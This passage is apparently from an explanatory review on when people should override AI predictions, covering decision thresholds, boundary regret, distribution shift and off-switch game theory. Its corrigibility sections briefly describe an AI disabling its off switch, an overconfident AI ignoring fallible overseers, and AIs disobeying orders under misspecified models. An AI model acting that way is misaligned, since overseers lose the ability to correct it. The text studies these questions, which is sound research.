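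The three radiologists saw only the X-ray, so whatever they added came from reading the same image differently. A radiologist who could also examine the patient might add more. However, the study used the opinions of five other radiologists as the correct answers, so the three would get credit for any habits they shared with those five, even habits unrelated to the state of the lung.

### Larger classes of model

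Eight algorithms are a small class, and people might have nothing to add to a larger one. Alur and colleagues therefore tested an infinite class, all decision trees that reach a prediction in at most five questions, on a different task. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. Some participants had no practice, and others first saw four, eight or twelve photographs with the answers. The trees used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were smiling.

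The model built from these trees was right 72.2% of the time, and the best of the four sets of people was right 67.3% of the time. The method sorted the test photographs into three groups of 259, 309 and 292. Within each group, the guesses of all four sets of people were still correlated with the outcomes, even the guesses of people who had no practice.

The evidence that no such tree could do the same is weaker than it looks. The model's predictions for the test photographs were all below 10% or above 90%, although it was wrong more than a quarter of the time. A model that overconfident has probably fitted quirks of its training data, so new photographs that it puts in the same group may not be indistinguishable. The researchers acknowledge that they can't necessarily verify indistinguishability, though they can still measure whether people's guesses are informative within each group.

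Alur and colleagues grouped the bleeding patients using decision trees, with at most three questions per patient about the nine inputs and the risk score. They formed the groups using the 2,893 patients and tested them on the remaining 724, who fell into seven groups. Within groups, the physicians' decisions were still correlated with the outcomes. But adding those decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. The researchers compared two overlapping error ranges. Since both sets of predictions cover the same 724 patients, comparing them patient by patient might have given a clearer answer. The estimated improvement would still be only about 6%, even though the physicians had passed the audit at odds of billions to one.

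Their judgment may be worth more if a hospital relies on it only in some groups. For each of the seven groups, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or let the physician decide, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. The researchers describe two of them:

| Policy | Decisions made by rule | Bad outcomes caught | Other patients admitted needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decides for everyone | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
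| Admit everyone in the highest-risk group, physician decides elsewhere | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Physician decides in one middle group, rule everywhere else | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

If 42% of the 724 patients had bad outcomes, the last policy would avoid about 98 needless admissions but miss about seven more patients who needed care. It would not meet US and international guidelines, which recommend that a rule catch at least 99% of patients who need care. The researchers also found these policies using results from the same 724 patients, and a policy that stands out among 2,187 will tend to do a little worse on new patients.

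### How much is the judgment worth?

An improvement in squared error is hard to interpret if what matters is how many patients get the right treatment. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure information by the payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from it. To check for private information, they compare the payoff from the model's inputs alone with the payoff from those inputs together with the person's decisions. If the second is higher, the person knows something the inputs leave out.

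For the thousand patients with the bedside sign, the doctor's judgment adds 20 correct diagnoses. By the same calculation, radiologists A and C would each add one correct diagnosis across the 148 X-rays, and B would add none. The radiologists' answers improve the probabilities by 3 to 8%, but this matters very little if only the number of correct diagnoses counts. It could matter much more to a doctor who needs to be 60% sure of illness before treating.

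This approach needs care when the inputs are detailed. Every X-ray is unique, so a program that memorised the images would appear to predict perfectly, and nobody could appear to add anything. Guo and colleagues therefore sort detailed inputs into broader clusters and check the payoff on cases not used in the sorting. In their 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues mention a similar comparison between a model trained with the expert's predictions and one trained without them, but note that most learning algorithms don't give a p-value as easy to interpret as the audit's.

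*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* uses this kind of measure to assess both what people add to an AI and what an AI adds to people. One example uses chest X-rays and radiologists' written reports to predict heart problems. Blood tests provide the correct answers, so radiologists aren't judged by other radiologists' opinions. The reports added information to all five AI models, and each model added information to the reports. But the radiologists may have known why another doctor ordered the scan, so it isn't clear how much of the information they added came from the image.

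Another example uses data on 5,524 people who judged whether videos were real or AI-generated fakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information in the study, while people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's prediction, their judgments contained about 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions alone. The same analysis can suggest what people and the AI each overlook. For instance, people made too little use of flickering faces, which are a sign of a fake.

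If people cannot agree on a payoff, the researchers suggest repeating the calculation for a wide range of payoffs. A source of information that does better under all of them is the better one whatever the decision-maker cares about.

### Extracting what a report adds

Once we know that radiologists' reports add something to a model, we still need to know which parts of a report to read. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick out those parts. First, a language model lists the findings that appear in a collection of texts, such as an enlarged heart, and marks which texts contain each one. A statistical model then estimates how the outcome depends on the findings and the existing recommendation together. Finally, the researchers train the language model to name the smallest set of findings that would improve the best decision for someone who already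 has the recommendation. The language model gets no reward for naming a finding that isn't in the text.

Guo and colleagues tested this approach on a problem where they knew the right answer. They created artificial recommendations about heart problems that left out two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. COMPLLLM matched these findings to the right patients better than the alternatives, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.42 for the next best. The findings it extracted from real radiology reports also improved on the predictions of an AI given only the X-rays. Two physicians who reviewed a handful of cases mostly found the results sensible, though one noticed that COMPLLLM had missed a patient's history of heart trouble.

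The researchers also tested whether such findings help people make better decisions. They asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The majority view of a large pool of annotators counted as the correct answer. Participants who saw the conversation and a recommendation were right 49.8% of the time, and adding COMPLLLM's findings raised this to 60.9%. Showing participants the prediction of a model trained directly on the task did not help (48.2%), although the prediction contained at least as much information as the findings. The recommendation came from one demographic group of human annotators, so the experiment does not measure what humans add to an AI.

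In another test, an older AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicted whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. It was right 76.6% of the time when given the paper and its human reviews, and 78.9% when also given COMPLLLM's findings from those reviews. The model already had the reviewers' information but hadn't made full use of it.

### What the records must contain

All these methods need past outcomes alongside the information that the human and the model each had, but in many jobs the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A lender, for example, doesn't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This is especially a problem for the audit, which uses only pairs of identical applicants for whom the loan officer made different predictions. If the lender rejects every applicant the officer expects to default, each of these pairs is missing one outcome. To fix this,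 the lender would have to approve some applicants despite the officer's doubts and record those doubts.

Decisions can also change the outcomes they are supposed to predict. Suppose a physician correctly senses that one of two apparently identical patients is about to deteriorate, and prevents the deterioration by admitting that patient. Neither patient then has a bad outcome, so the records don't show that the physician was right. The methods work better for problems such as diagnosis, because the physician's opinion doesn't affect whether the patient already has the disease.

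The results also describe the experts and cases in the records, usually pooled. The audit of the bleeding patients doesn't show that any particular physician adds information, and some may add none. The hospital would need to repeat the test if it started seeing different patients or its physicians started relying on the score.

Finally, a result about every model in one class may not hold for models outside it. The X-ray result covers only eight algorithms that researchers had already studied by 2021. A newer algorithm might recognise some of the 42 healthy patients, and the radiologists might then have less to add. A hospital can find out by adding the new algorithm to the class and forming the groups again. The audit of the bleeding patients supports a broader claim, because no model can separate patients whose inputs are all identical. But a hospital could reduce the physicians' advantage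 by giving its model a tenth input, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

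## How do stakes and goals change who should decide?

For the emergency physicians, admitting a bleeding patient needlessly was a smaller mistake than sending home someone who needed urgent treatment, but the two weigh the same in a simple count of errors. When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the best decision can go against the more likely diagnosis.

### The decision threshold

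Suppose that missing a disease does five times as much harm as treating a healthy person. Give a needless treatment a cost of 1 and a missed disease a cost of 5. If a patient has probability *p* of being ill, treating costs 1 × (1 − *p*) on average and not treating costs 5 × *p*. Treating is better when 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%. This is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best action changes. In general,

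decision threshold = cost of needless treatment ÷ (cost of needless treatment + cost of missed disease)

Pauker and Kassirer set out this approach for doctors in 1980. When both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, as the confidence-gap rule assumes.

Now suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of having the disease. It is 90% sure that each one is healthy, and it recommends no treatment. A doctor then looks for a sign that the AI never receives. (The numbers are made up.)

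| | Ill | Healthy | Share ill | Cost of not treating | Cost of treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 50 | 150 | 25% | 250 | 150 |
| Sign absent | 50 | 750 | 6.25% | 250 | 750 |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% | 500 | 900 |

For a patient with the sign, the doctor's estimate rises from 10% to 25%. She still thinks the AI is probably right that the patient is healthy, but she should override its recommendation. Treating the 200 patients with the sign costs 150, while leaving them untreated costs 250, so her overrides reduce the total cost from 500 to 400. The confidence-gap rule can't produce this improvement, because she and the AI both favour "healthy".

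Three-quarters of these overrides lead to needless treatment. If a hospital judged the doctor by how often the patients she treated against the AI's advice turned out to be ill, it would see a success rate of 25% and might tell her to stop overriding the AI.

The costs also determine how strong the evidence for overriding must be. The AI's 10% chance of illness is odds of 1 to 9, and the treatment threshold of 1/6 is odds of 1 to 5, so a sign must be 1.8 times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones to justify treatment. With equal costs, it would have to be nine times as common, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Overriding in the other direction becomes harder. If the AI gives a 90% chance of illness, the doctor needs evidence that is 45 times as common among healthy patients as among ill ones before she should withhold treatment.

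Among the clinic's first thousand patients, the doctor was right to override the AI for the 100 with the bedside sign. That changes if a missed disease does five times as much harm as a needless treatment. Those overrides avoid 60 needless treatments but miss 40 ill patients, which is as harmful as 200 needless treatments. The doctor should then treat all 1,000 patients, as the AI recommends.

Sometimes a person should override an AI even with no more information than the AI has. Suppose a developer has set a system to report "no disease" whenever the probability of disease is below 50%. The system will report "no disease" for a patient with a 30% chance of illness, but a doctor whose threshold for treatment is 1/6 should treat that patient. A label without a probability is hard to use unless the doctor knows how the developer weighed missed illness against unnecessary treatment.

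### Information that doesn't change the decision

The audits by Alur and colleagues test whether experts know something that a model doesn't. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that such knowledge is useful only if it would change what someone does. They propose measuring boundary regret, which is the expected loss from keeping the action chosen on the AI's probability after the person's information has come in:

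boundary regret = value of the best action now − value now of the action chosen on the AI's probability alone

For a patient with the sign in the table above, the expected cost is 1.25 without treatment and 0.75 with it, so the boundary regret is 0.5. For a patient without the sign, not treating is still best, so the boundary regret is zero. Since 20% of patients have the sign, the average regret is 0.1 per patient, or 100 for all 1,000, which is exactly how much the doctor's overrides saved.

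Shah and colleagues prove that the two always match: the value of consulting a person equals the average boundary regret. The proof is short.

- Before the person answers, the best available action is the one chosen on the AI's probability. The value of consulting is the average value of the best action afterwards, minus the value of that original action.
- The possible later probabilities average back to the AI's. Here, 20% × 25% plus 80% × 6.25% is 10%.
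- The expected value of any fixed action changes in a straight line with the probability. The original action therefore has the same value at 10% as it has on average at 25% and 6.25%.
- We can therefore compare the best action with the original one separately for each possible answer. The difference for each answer is its boundary regret.

Boundary regret is never negative, so its average is zero only if every answer the person might give leaves the original action best. In that case, consulting the person does not improve the decision, however much it improves the forecast.

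A fact that wouldn't change a decision alone can change it when combined with another. Suppose the AI gives a patient a 10% chance of illness, treatment is justified above 1/6 (about 17%), and the patient has two independent signs that are each 1.5 times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. One sign raises the probability to only 14%, but both together raise it to 20%. A doctor who ignored each sign because it didn't change the decision by itself would leave this patient untreated.

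### Three sets of costs for the same X-rays

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on the 500 chest X-rays that Alur and colleagues had used. For each of the 25 pairings of five radiologists with five conditions, they treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. They estimated how much each radiologist's yes or no changed the probability given by an image classifier. On average, the radiologists' answers greatly improved the predictions.

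The researchers calculated boundary regret under three sets of costs. The last column covers, for each radiologist, the 10% of X-rays on which their answer differed most from the classifier's probability.

| Costlier error | Decision threshold | Correlation between predictive gain and boundary regret | Pairs with any boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
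| Neither | 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| Missed disease, five times | 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28.3% |
| False alarm, five times | 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97.4% |

If a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed disease, a doctor should act only when the probability of disease is above 83%. The classifier rarely gave a probability that high, and a radiologist's "yes" usually did not raise it that far. As a result, the radiologist's answer would not have changed the decision in 97.4% of the strongest disagreements. If the two errors were equally bad, the answer could have changed the decision in most of those cases.

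The next test was whether boundary regret can help a hospital choose which X-rays to send to a radiologist. The method predicts what the radiologist might say and how much each answer would be worth. The table shows the average gain per X-ray when radiologists review a tenth of them, with the less serious error counted as a loss of 1.

| How the hospital chooses X-rays | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 1/6 | Threshold 5/6 |
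|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
| Closest to the threshold | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| Most predictive information from the radiologist | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| At random | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

Choosing the X-rays closest to the threshold did nearly as well as the full method and required no model of the radiologist. Choosing the ones where the radiologist would add most to the prediction was only slightly better than choosing at random.

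The gains would probably be smaller with a good classifier. With equal costs, reviewing a random tenth of the X-rays gave 0.039 more correct diagnoses per X-ray, a net correction in about 39% of the cases reviewed, so the classifier alone must have been wrong at least that often. Part of the gain may also come from the formula that added the radiologist's answer, rather than from the answer itself. The formula could remove a general lean towards "ill" or "healthy", which the researchers' calibration of the classifier couldn't do because it only stretched or shrank the probabilities.

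Shah and colleagues compared seven very accurate classifiers of everyday images with 50 human annotators. In this second dataset, at least 94% of the strongest disagreements had no boundary regret at each of the three thresholds, because the classifiers were usually too confident for a person's answer to change the decision.

The method also depends on weighting errors correctly. When missed diseases were five times as serious as false alarms, ranking X-rays as if both were equally serious selected none of the X-rays that the correct ranking did, for review budgets of up to 20%. The AI's estimates also need to be well calibrated, especially near the threshold. In one simulation, multiplying or dividing the AI's estimated odds by 2.7 made the method assign value to consulting a person in about half of the cases where doing so was worthless.

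### When only the person knows the goal

So far, the doctor and the AI have agreed on how bad each outcome would be. Often only the person affected knows this. One patient may want any treatment that offers a few more months, while another with an identical scan would rather stay at home. This private information about goals can justify overriding an AI that is right about all the medical facts.

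*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that wants what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The AI is considering an action and has three options. It can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the AI off, or switch itself off. The person knows what the action is worth to her but can't fully explain her preferences to the AI.

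Suppose an AI is 90% sure an action is worth 1 to the person it works for, with a 10% chance that it is worth −5. Stopping the action is worth 0. Acting immediately yields 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If the AI waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, which yields 0.9 on average. The AI should therefore wait, even though it is 90% sure she will say yes.

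Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never does worse by letting a perfectly rational person decide than by acting on its own or stopping. It does better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, because her decision reveals which it is and the AI can't lose by finding out.

### How reliable must the person be?

People make mistakes, and some cannot judge when to switch an AI off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula that covers any pattern of human error.

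If the person judges correctly with probability *r*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

0.9*r* − 0.5(1 − *r*) = 1.4*r* − 0.5

Waiting yields more than the 0.4 from acting when *r* is above about 64%. If the bad outcome loses only 1, acting yields 0.8 and waiting yields *r* − 0.1, so the person must be right more than 90% of the time for waiting to be better. The two errors are then equally bad, and the result matches the confidence-gap rule, which requires the person to be more reliable than the AI is confident.

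| Cost of the bad outcome | Best choice without the person | Consult the person if she is right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act (worth 0.8) | 90% of the time |
| 5 | Act (worth 0.4) | 64% of the time |
| 9 | Act or stop (both worth 0) | 50% of the time |
| 20 | Stop (worth 0) | 69% of the time |

The person needs the least skill when the loss from the bad outcome is 9, because acting and stopping are then equally good and the AI has no useful default. When the loss is larger, the AI would stop on its own, so the person's role changes from vetoing the action to permitting it. Someone who approves too easily then does more damage, and the required accuracy rises again.

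The kind of mistake matters as well as how often it happens. A veto is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it blocks. When the bad outcome counts as a loss of 5, a supervisor who stops every bad action is still worth consulting even if they also stop up to 55% of the good ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a person allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −5 under 1% of the time. Waiting for this person's decision yields about 0.65 on average, compared with 0.4 from acting immediately. If the bad outcome is worth −1 instead, waiting yields 0.63 and acting immediately yields 0.8, so the AI should act. The assumption favours human oversight because it makes people most reliable when the stakes are highest. It wouldn't hold for the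 toddler, or for anyone who can't recognise a disaster in advance.

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, the same choice is between trusting the AI's belief and trusting the person to choose well.

That 2025 paper reduces the problem to the probability that the action is the one the person prefers and the probability that she will act rationally when asked.

An overconfident AI gets this comparison wrong. Suppose an action is good 90% of the time, but the AI believes it is good 99% of the time. If a bad outcome is worth −5, the AI would consult only a person who is right more than 95% of the time, when the correct threshold is 64%. It would ignore someone who is right 80% of the time, and average 0.4 instead of 0.62. An AI that is completely certain has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches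 a similar conclusion in a model where the person sends the AI signals about her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But too much uncertainty makes an AI useless, because it keeps asking about things it could have worked out.

These calculations assume that the AI is trying to benefit the person, so they don't show that an AI with other goals would accept a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their game, the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about her preferences. If the AI could learn about them another way, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

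### Obeying an imperfect person

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a person who gives an AI a series of orders. The AI knows which features of an outcome she might care about, but it has to infer from her orders how much she cares about each. If she sometimes orders the wrong thing, an ideal AI that acts on its inferences does better than one that always obeys. The less reliable she is, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the AI takes longer to learn from her orders because they are noisier evidence.

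This result holds only if the AI's model includes the right features. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features the person cared about from the AI's model. The AI then disobeyed more often than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with an AI that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. The AI became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

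A patient who keeps refusing the drug that an AI ranks first might be making a mistake, or might care about a side effect that the AI's model leaves out. Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect the second case. The AI obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. With their method of inference, an AI whose model includes the right features should almost always agree with a single order. If the AI often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The researchers conclude that AI systems should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better.

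### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove that assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

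| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which kind of code it is asking about. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall payoff of 1. The best policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, so she can refuse it on version 1.0 and accept it on version 2.0. This raises the overall payoff to 1.75, even though the AI sometimes runs legacy code that she would have wanted to stop.

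The AI can skip the question only because the penalty for mistakenly running legacy code on version 2.0 is just 1. If the penalty were more than 3, the AI should discard legacy code rather than run it.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. The same is true if the other side can communicate everything it has observed. In the file example, if the AI told the person what kind of code it had, it could leave the decision to her, and the average payoff would rise to 2.

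Giving the person somewhat more information can, surprisingly, mean that she should decide less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, she at first sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, and the best policy is for the AI always to ask. If she can see the full number, the AI should ask about one kind of code and run the other without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues don't know how common such cases are outside their examples. They also assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, that the person is rational and that she and the AI have the same goal.

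Designers may want an AI to defer even when acting alone would bring a higher payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts this game and shows that, in the adapted version, giving the AI a small set of separate objectives is enough to guarantee that it accepts human correction.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies how a request for oversight can fail. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. She knows how much she values speed and safety, but the robot doesn't. For her, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't.

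Her threshold comes from the same formula as the doctor's. Stopping a safe retrieval loses 430 and allowing a dangerous one loses 840, so she should stop the robot if the chance of danger is above 430 ÷ 1,270, or 34%. Before hearing from the robot, she puts the chance at 30%. On that estimate, the retrieval is worth 49 on average, so she would let it go ahead.

The robot can either proceed or ask for oversight, which lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator doesn't treat the request as evidence, her estimate stays at 30% and she approves the retrieval, so the robot gains nothing by asking and pulls down the stack. If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the request raises her estimate to 100%, and she stops the retrieval. Asking is then worthwhile if there is more than a 12% chance (100 ÷ 840) that she would want to stop a dangerous retrieval. The robot puts that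 chance at 50%.

Tong also considers repeated rounds, in which the operator may learn from accidents that this robot's fast retrievals are dangerous. Alternatively, the robot can ask whenever it finds a danger, even if she ignores the first request, so that she takes the next one seriously. A real robot could avoid much of the problem by sending her a picture of the bracket, but in the model it can only send the request itself. The request warns her only if the robot doesn't also ask about sound shelves. If it did, her estimate would stay at 30% after a request, and she would approve the dangerous retrieval along with the safe ones.

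## What happens when a case differs from the model's training data?

In most of the examples so far, the AI was calibrated for the cases it was scoring. Developers check calibration on past cases, and the result carries over only to new cases that resemble them. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for a system that combines a person's list of possible answers with an AI's. Their basic version works only if new cases are exchangeable with the ones used to tune it, which roughly means that shuffling the two sets together would not disturb any pattern. They call this assumption fragile in practice.

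A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and the cases it is now used on. Knowing about such a shift can justify overriding a model with an excellent record, but the right response depends on what has changed.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate | What ill and healthy patients look like | A hospital's model moves to a general practice, where the disease is rarer |
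| The mix of inputs | The chance of illness for any given inputs | A model trained mostly on young adults now scores older ones |
| The link between inputs and outcome | Often the inputs themselves | A new virus causes the same symptoms as an old one |

Researchers call a change in the inputs alone "covariate shift", as *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (2024) explains. A change in how the inputs relate to the outcome has several names, including "target drift", the term used in *Quantifying Distribution Shifts and Uncertainties for Enhanced Model Robustness in Machine Learning* (2024).

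### A rarer disease

Suppose a developer trains and checks an AI on 2,000 hospital patients, half of them ill. A certain set of findings appears in 45% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones, and the AI correctly gives patients with those findings a 90% chance of being ill. A general practice then starts using the AI, but only 5% of its patients have the disease. (The numbers are made up.)

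| | Ill, with these findings | Healthy, with these findings | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (1,000 ill, 1,000 healthy) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| General practice (100 ill, 1,900 healthy) | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The findings are still nine times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones, and the AI still reports a 90% chance of illness. But healthy patients so outnumber ill ones that most people with these findings are healthy. A doctor who knows how rare the disease is in her practice, and is only 60% sure that the patient is healthy, should override the AI if the two kinds of error are equally bad. She is slightly underconfident, since the chance that the patient is healthy is 68%.

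The AI's 90% is wrong here, and the doctor needs only knowledge of her practice to override it, not extra evidence about the patient. In the case of the lender whose borrowers nearly all repay, the AI's 90% was accurate, but the loan officer had extra evidence about the borrower.

The general correction is

corrected odds = AI's odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

For the general practice, that is 9 × (1/19 ÷ 1) = 0.47, or 32%.

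| Share of patients who are ill where the AI is used | What the AI's 90% means there |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

The more likely diagnosis changes when the base rate falls below 10%, so the doctor doesn't need a precise figure. If only 10 of her last 200 patients had the disease, she can be fairly sure that the base rate among her patients is below 10%. The same correction applies to every score the AI gives, so it is better to ask the developer to build it in than to override the AI one patient at a time.

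The correction assumes that ill patients show the same signs in the hospital and the general practice, which may not be true. People in hospital tend to be at a later stage of a disease, with more obvious signs. If only 20% of the ill patients in the general practice had these findings, the AI's 90% would correspond to a 17% chance of illness there, not 32%.

### Why a model can be most confident about the strangest cases

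Models learn an approximation that fits where they had training data, so they can make larger errors when the mix of inputs changes. A model that had learned the correct probability for every possible input would not have this problem. *Quantifying Distribution Shifts and Uncertainties for Enhanced Model Robustness in Machine Learning* reports a simulation in which a model predicted the pressure of a gas from its volume, amount and temperature. The laws of physics stayed the same, but the model's average error was 26% on cases like its training data and 60% on cases with a different mix of inputs.

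Errors like these would do less harm if the model's confidence fell when it made them, but it can rise instead. Suppose a factory's model predicts from a pump's temperature whether the pump will fail this week. Its training data run from 60 to 80 degrees. In that range, the odds of failure are even at 70 degrees and double with every 5-degree rise. At 80 degrees, the model correctly gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If the sensor then reads 120 degrees, the model keeps doubling the odds, ten times from 70 degrees, and gives 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

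The model has no data on pumps at 120 degrees. An engineer may know that these pumps switch themselves off at 90 degrees, so a 120-degree reading most likely comes from a broken sensor. She might be only mildly confident that the pump is fine, but she has a much better reason for her view than the model has for its 99.9% confidence.

The model's confidence depends on how far the input is from 70 degrees, the point where its answer would change, and not on how far it is from the training data. Many neural networks share this problem. A network built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, computes a function made of a finite number of straight-line pieces. Far enough from the data, its internal scores therefore usually keep growing in a straight line, and its confidence approaches 100%.

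A separate measure of how unusual a case is can help. For the pump, the simplest version would be an alert for any temperature outside 60 to 80 degrees. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* proposes using clusters and distances to judge how reliable a neural network's prediction is, but applies them to the network's output probabilities. This method might miss the broken sensor, because a probability of 99.9% can look like any other confident prediction of failure.

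### When the same inputs mean something else

A changed link is harder to detect, because the inputs may look ordinary. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) gives the example of a model that diagnoses Covid and then meets an unusual number of patients with SARS, a related disease, and diagnoses some of them with Covid. Findings that nearly always meant Covid in the training data now often mean SARS, but the model's inputs and confidence may not reflect the change. A doctor who has read about a SARS outbreak has reason to treat every positive result as weaker evidence of Covid.

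A change in facts the model never receives has the same effect. For example, a tenth of the thousand patients in the first section had the bedside sign. In a clinic where half of the patients have it, only 68% of those given a 90% chance of illness by the AI would be ill, halfway between the rates of illness with the sign (40%) and without it (95.6%). The doctor would see a different mix of patients, but the AI never receives the sign, so the same inputs would now go with a different chance of illness.

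No formula can correct for a changed link without information about the new situation, such as recent outcomes. Noorani and colleagues show how a system can use outcomes as they arrive. Suppose a doctor lists the possible diagnoses, the AI removes some and adds others, and the hospital wants the AI to remove no more than 10% of the correct diagnoses that doctors list. The system loosens its cutoff for keeping diagnoses by nine small steps each time the AI removes a correct one, and tightens it by one step each time the AI keeps a correct one. These steps balance out when the AI removes one correct diagnosis in ten, however the patients change.

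This controls the error rate over a long run of cases, not the risk for the next patient, and it works only if somebody finds out the correct diagnosis each time. Noorani and colleagues also describe a shift caused by the collaboration itself. A doctor who learns which patients the AI handles well may start listing different diagnoses for them, and the AI's old cutoffs would no longer fit.

### Do people do better on unfamiliar cases?

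People might have an advantage when a case is new, since they can draw on general knowledge that a narrow model lacks. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this idea in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They pointed out that most earlier experiments had split one dataset at random into training and test cases, so the AI never faced anything unfamiliar. They instead separated familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, for instance by training a model on older defendants and testing it on younger ones. With the AI's help, participants predicted whether defendants from two datasets would reoffend, or predicted someone's profession from a short biography.

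In all three datasets, people helped by the AI tended to do worse than the AI alone on familiar cases. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, and people predicting reoffending occasionally did slightly better than the AI. A smaller gap is weak evidence of human skill, because the gap also shrinks if the AI gets worse. Better evidence is that people predicting reoffending were less likely to go along with the AI's wrong predictions when the case was unfamiliar.

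By contrast, people followed the AI more often on unfamiliar biographies than on familiar ones, although Liu and colleagues had expected people to have better intuitions about professions than about reoffending. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin also found in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) that people relied on the AI more on unfamiliar cases, even though it performed worse on them.

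One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases also make people less sure of themselves. If so, the confidence-gap rule would make the problem worse, because a person's confidence would fall while the model's stayed the same or rose, as it did for the pump. The rule would then favour the AI most strongly where it was least reliable.

Liu and colleagues also let participants change a defendant's details and see how the AI's prediction changed. People found this helpful, but it didn't make them more accurate. Those predicting reoffending became more likely to fixate on age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* instead asked people to identify in advance the kinds of case in which to trust the model. All of these experiments predate current language models, which have much broader training than a model built for one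 task, so a case that was unfamiliar to the older models may be familiar to a newer one.

### When a person's experience is out of date

The arithmetic of changed base rates also applies to people. A doctor who spent twenty years at the hospital where half the patients had the disease may feel 90% sure of the diagnosis when she sees the same findings in general practice, where the disease is rarer. Unless she adjusts for that difference, she will be right 32% of the time.

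Agreement between a person and an AI is then much less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a doctor and an AI both learned from the hospital's patients, and their evidence is independent. If the AI gives a probability of 90% and the doctor gives 80%, the combined probability would be 97% at the hospital but only 65% in the general practice.

People's experience can become outdated too. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* suggests that generative AI could mislead human judgment by flooding the world with fabricated content. An insurance clerk may have learned over many years to trust clear photographs of dented cars, but during those years such pictures were hard to fake. Length of experience is therefore a poor guide to who should decide. It matters more whether the person has recently seen similar cases and learned how they turned out.

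### Using an AI of unknown quality

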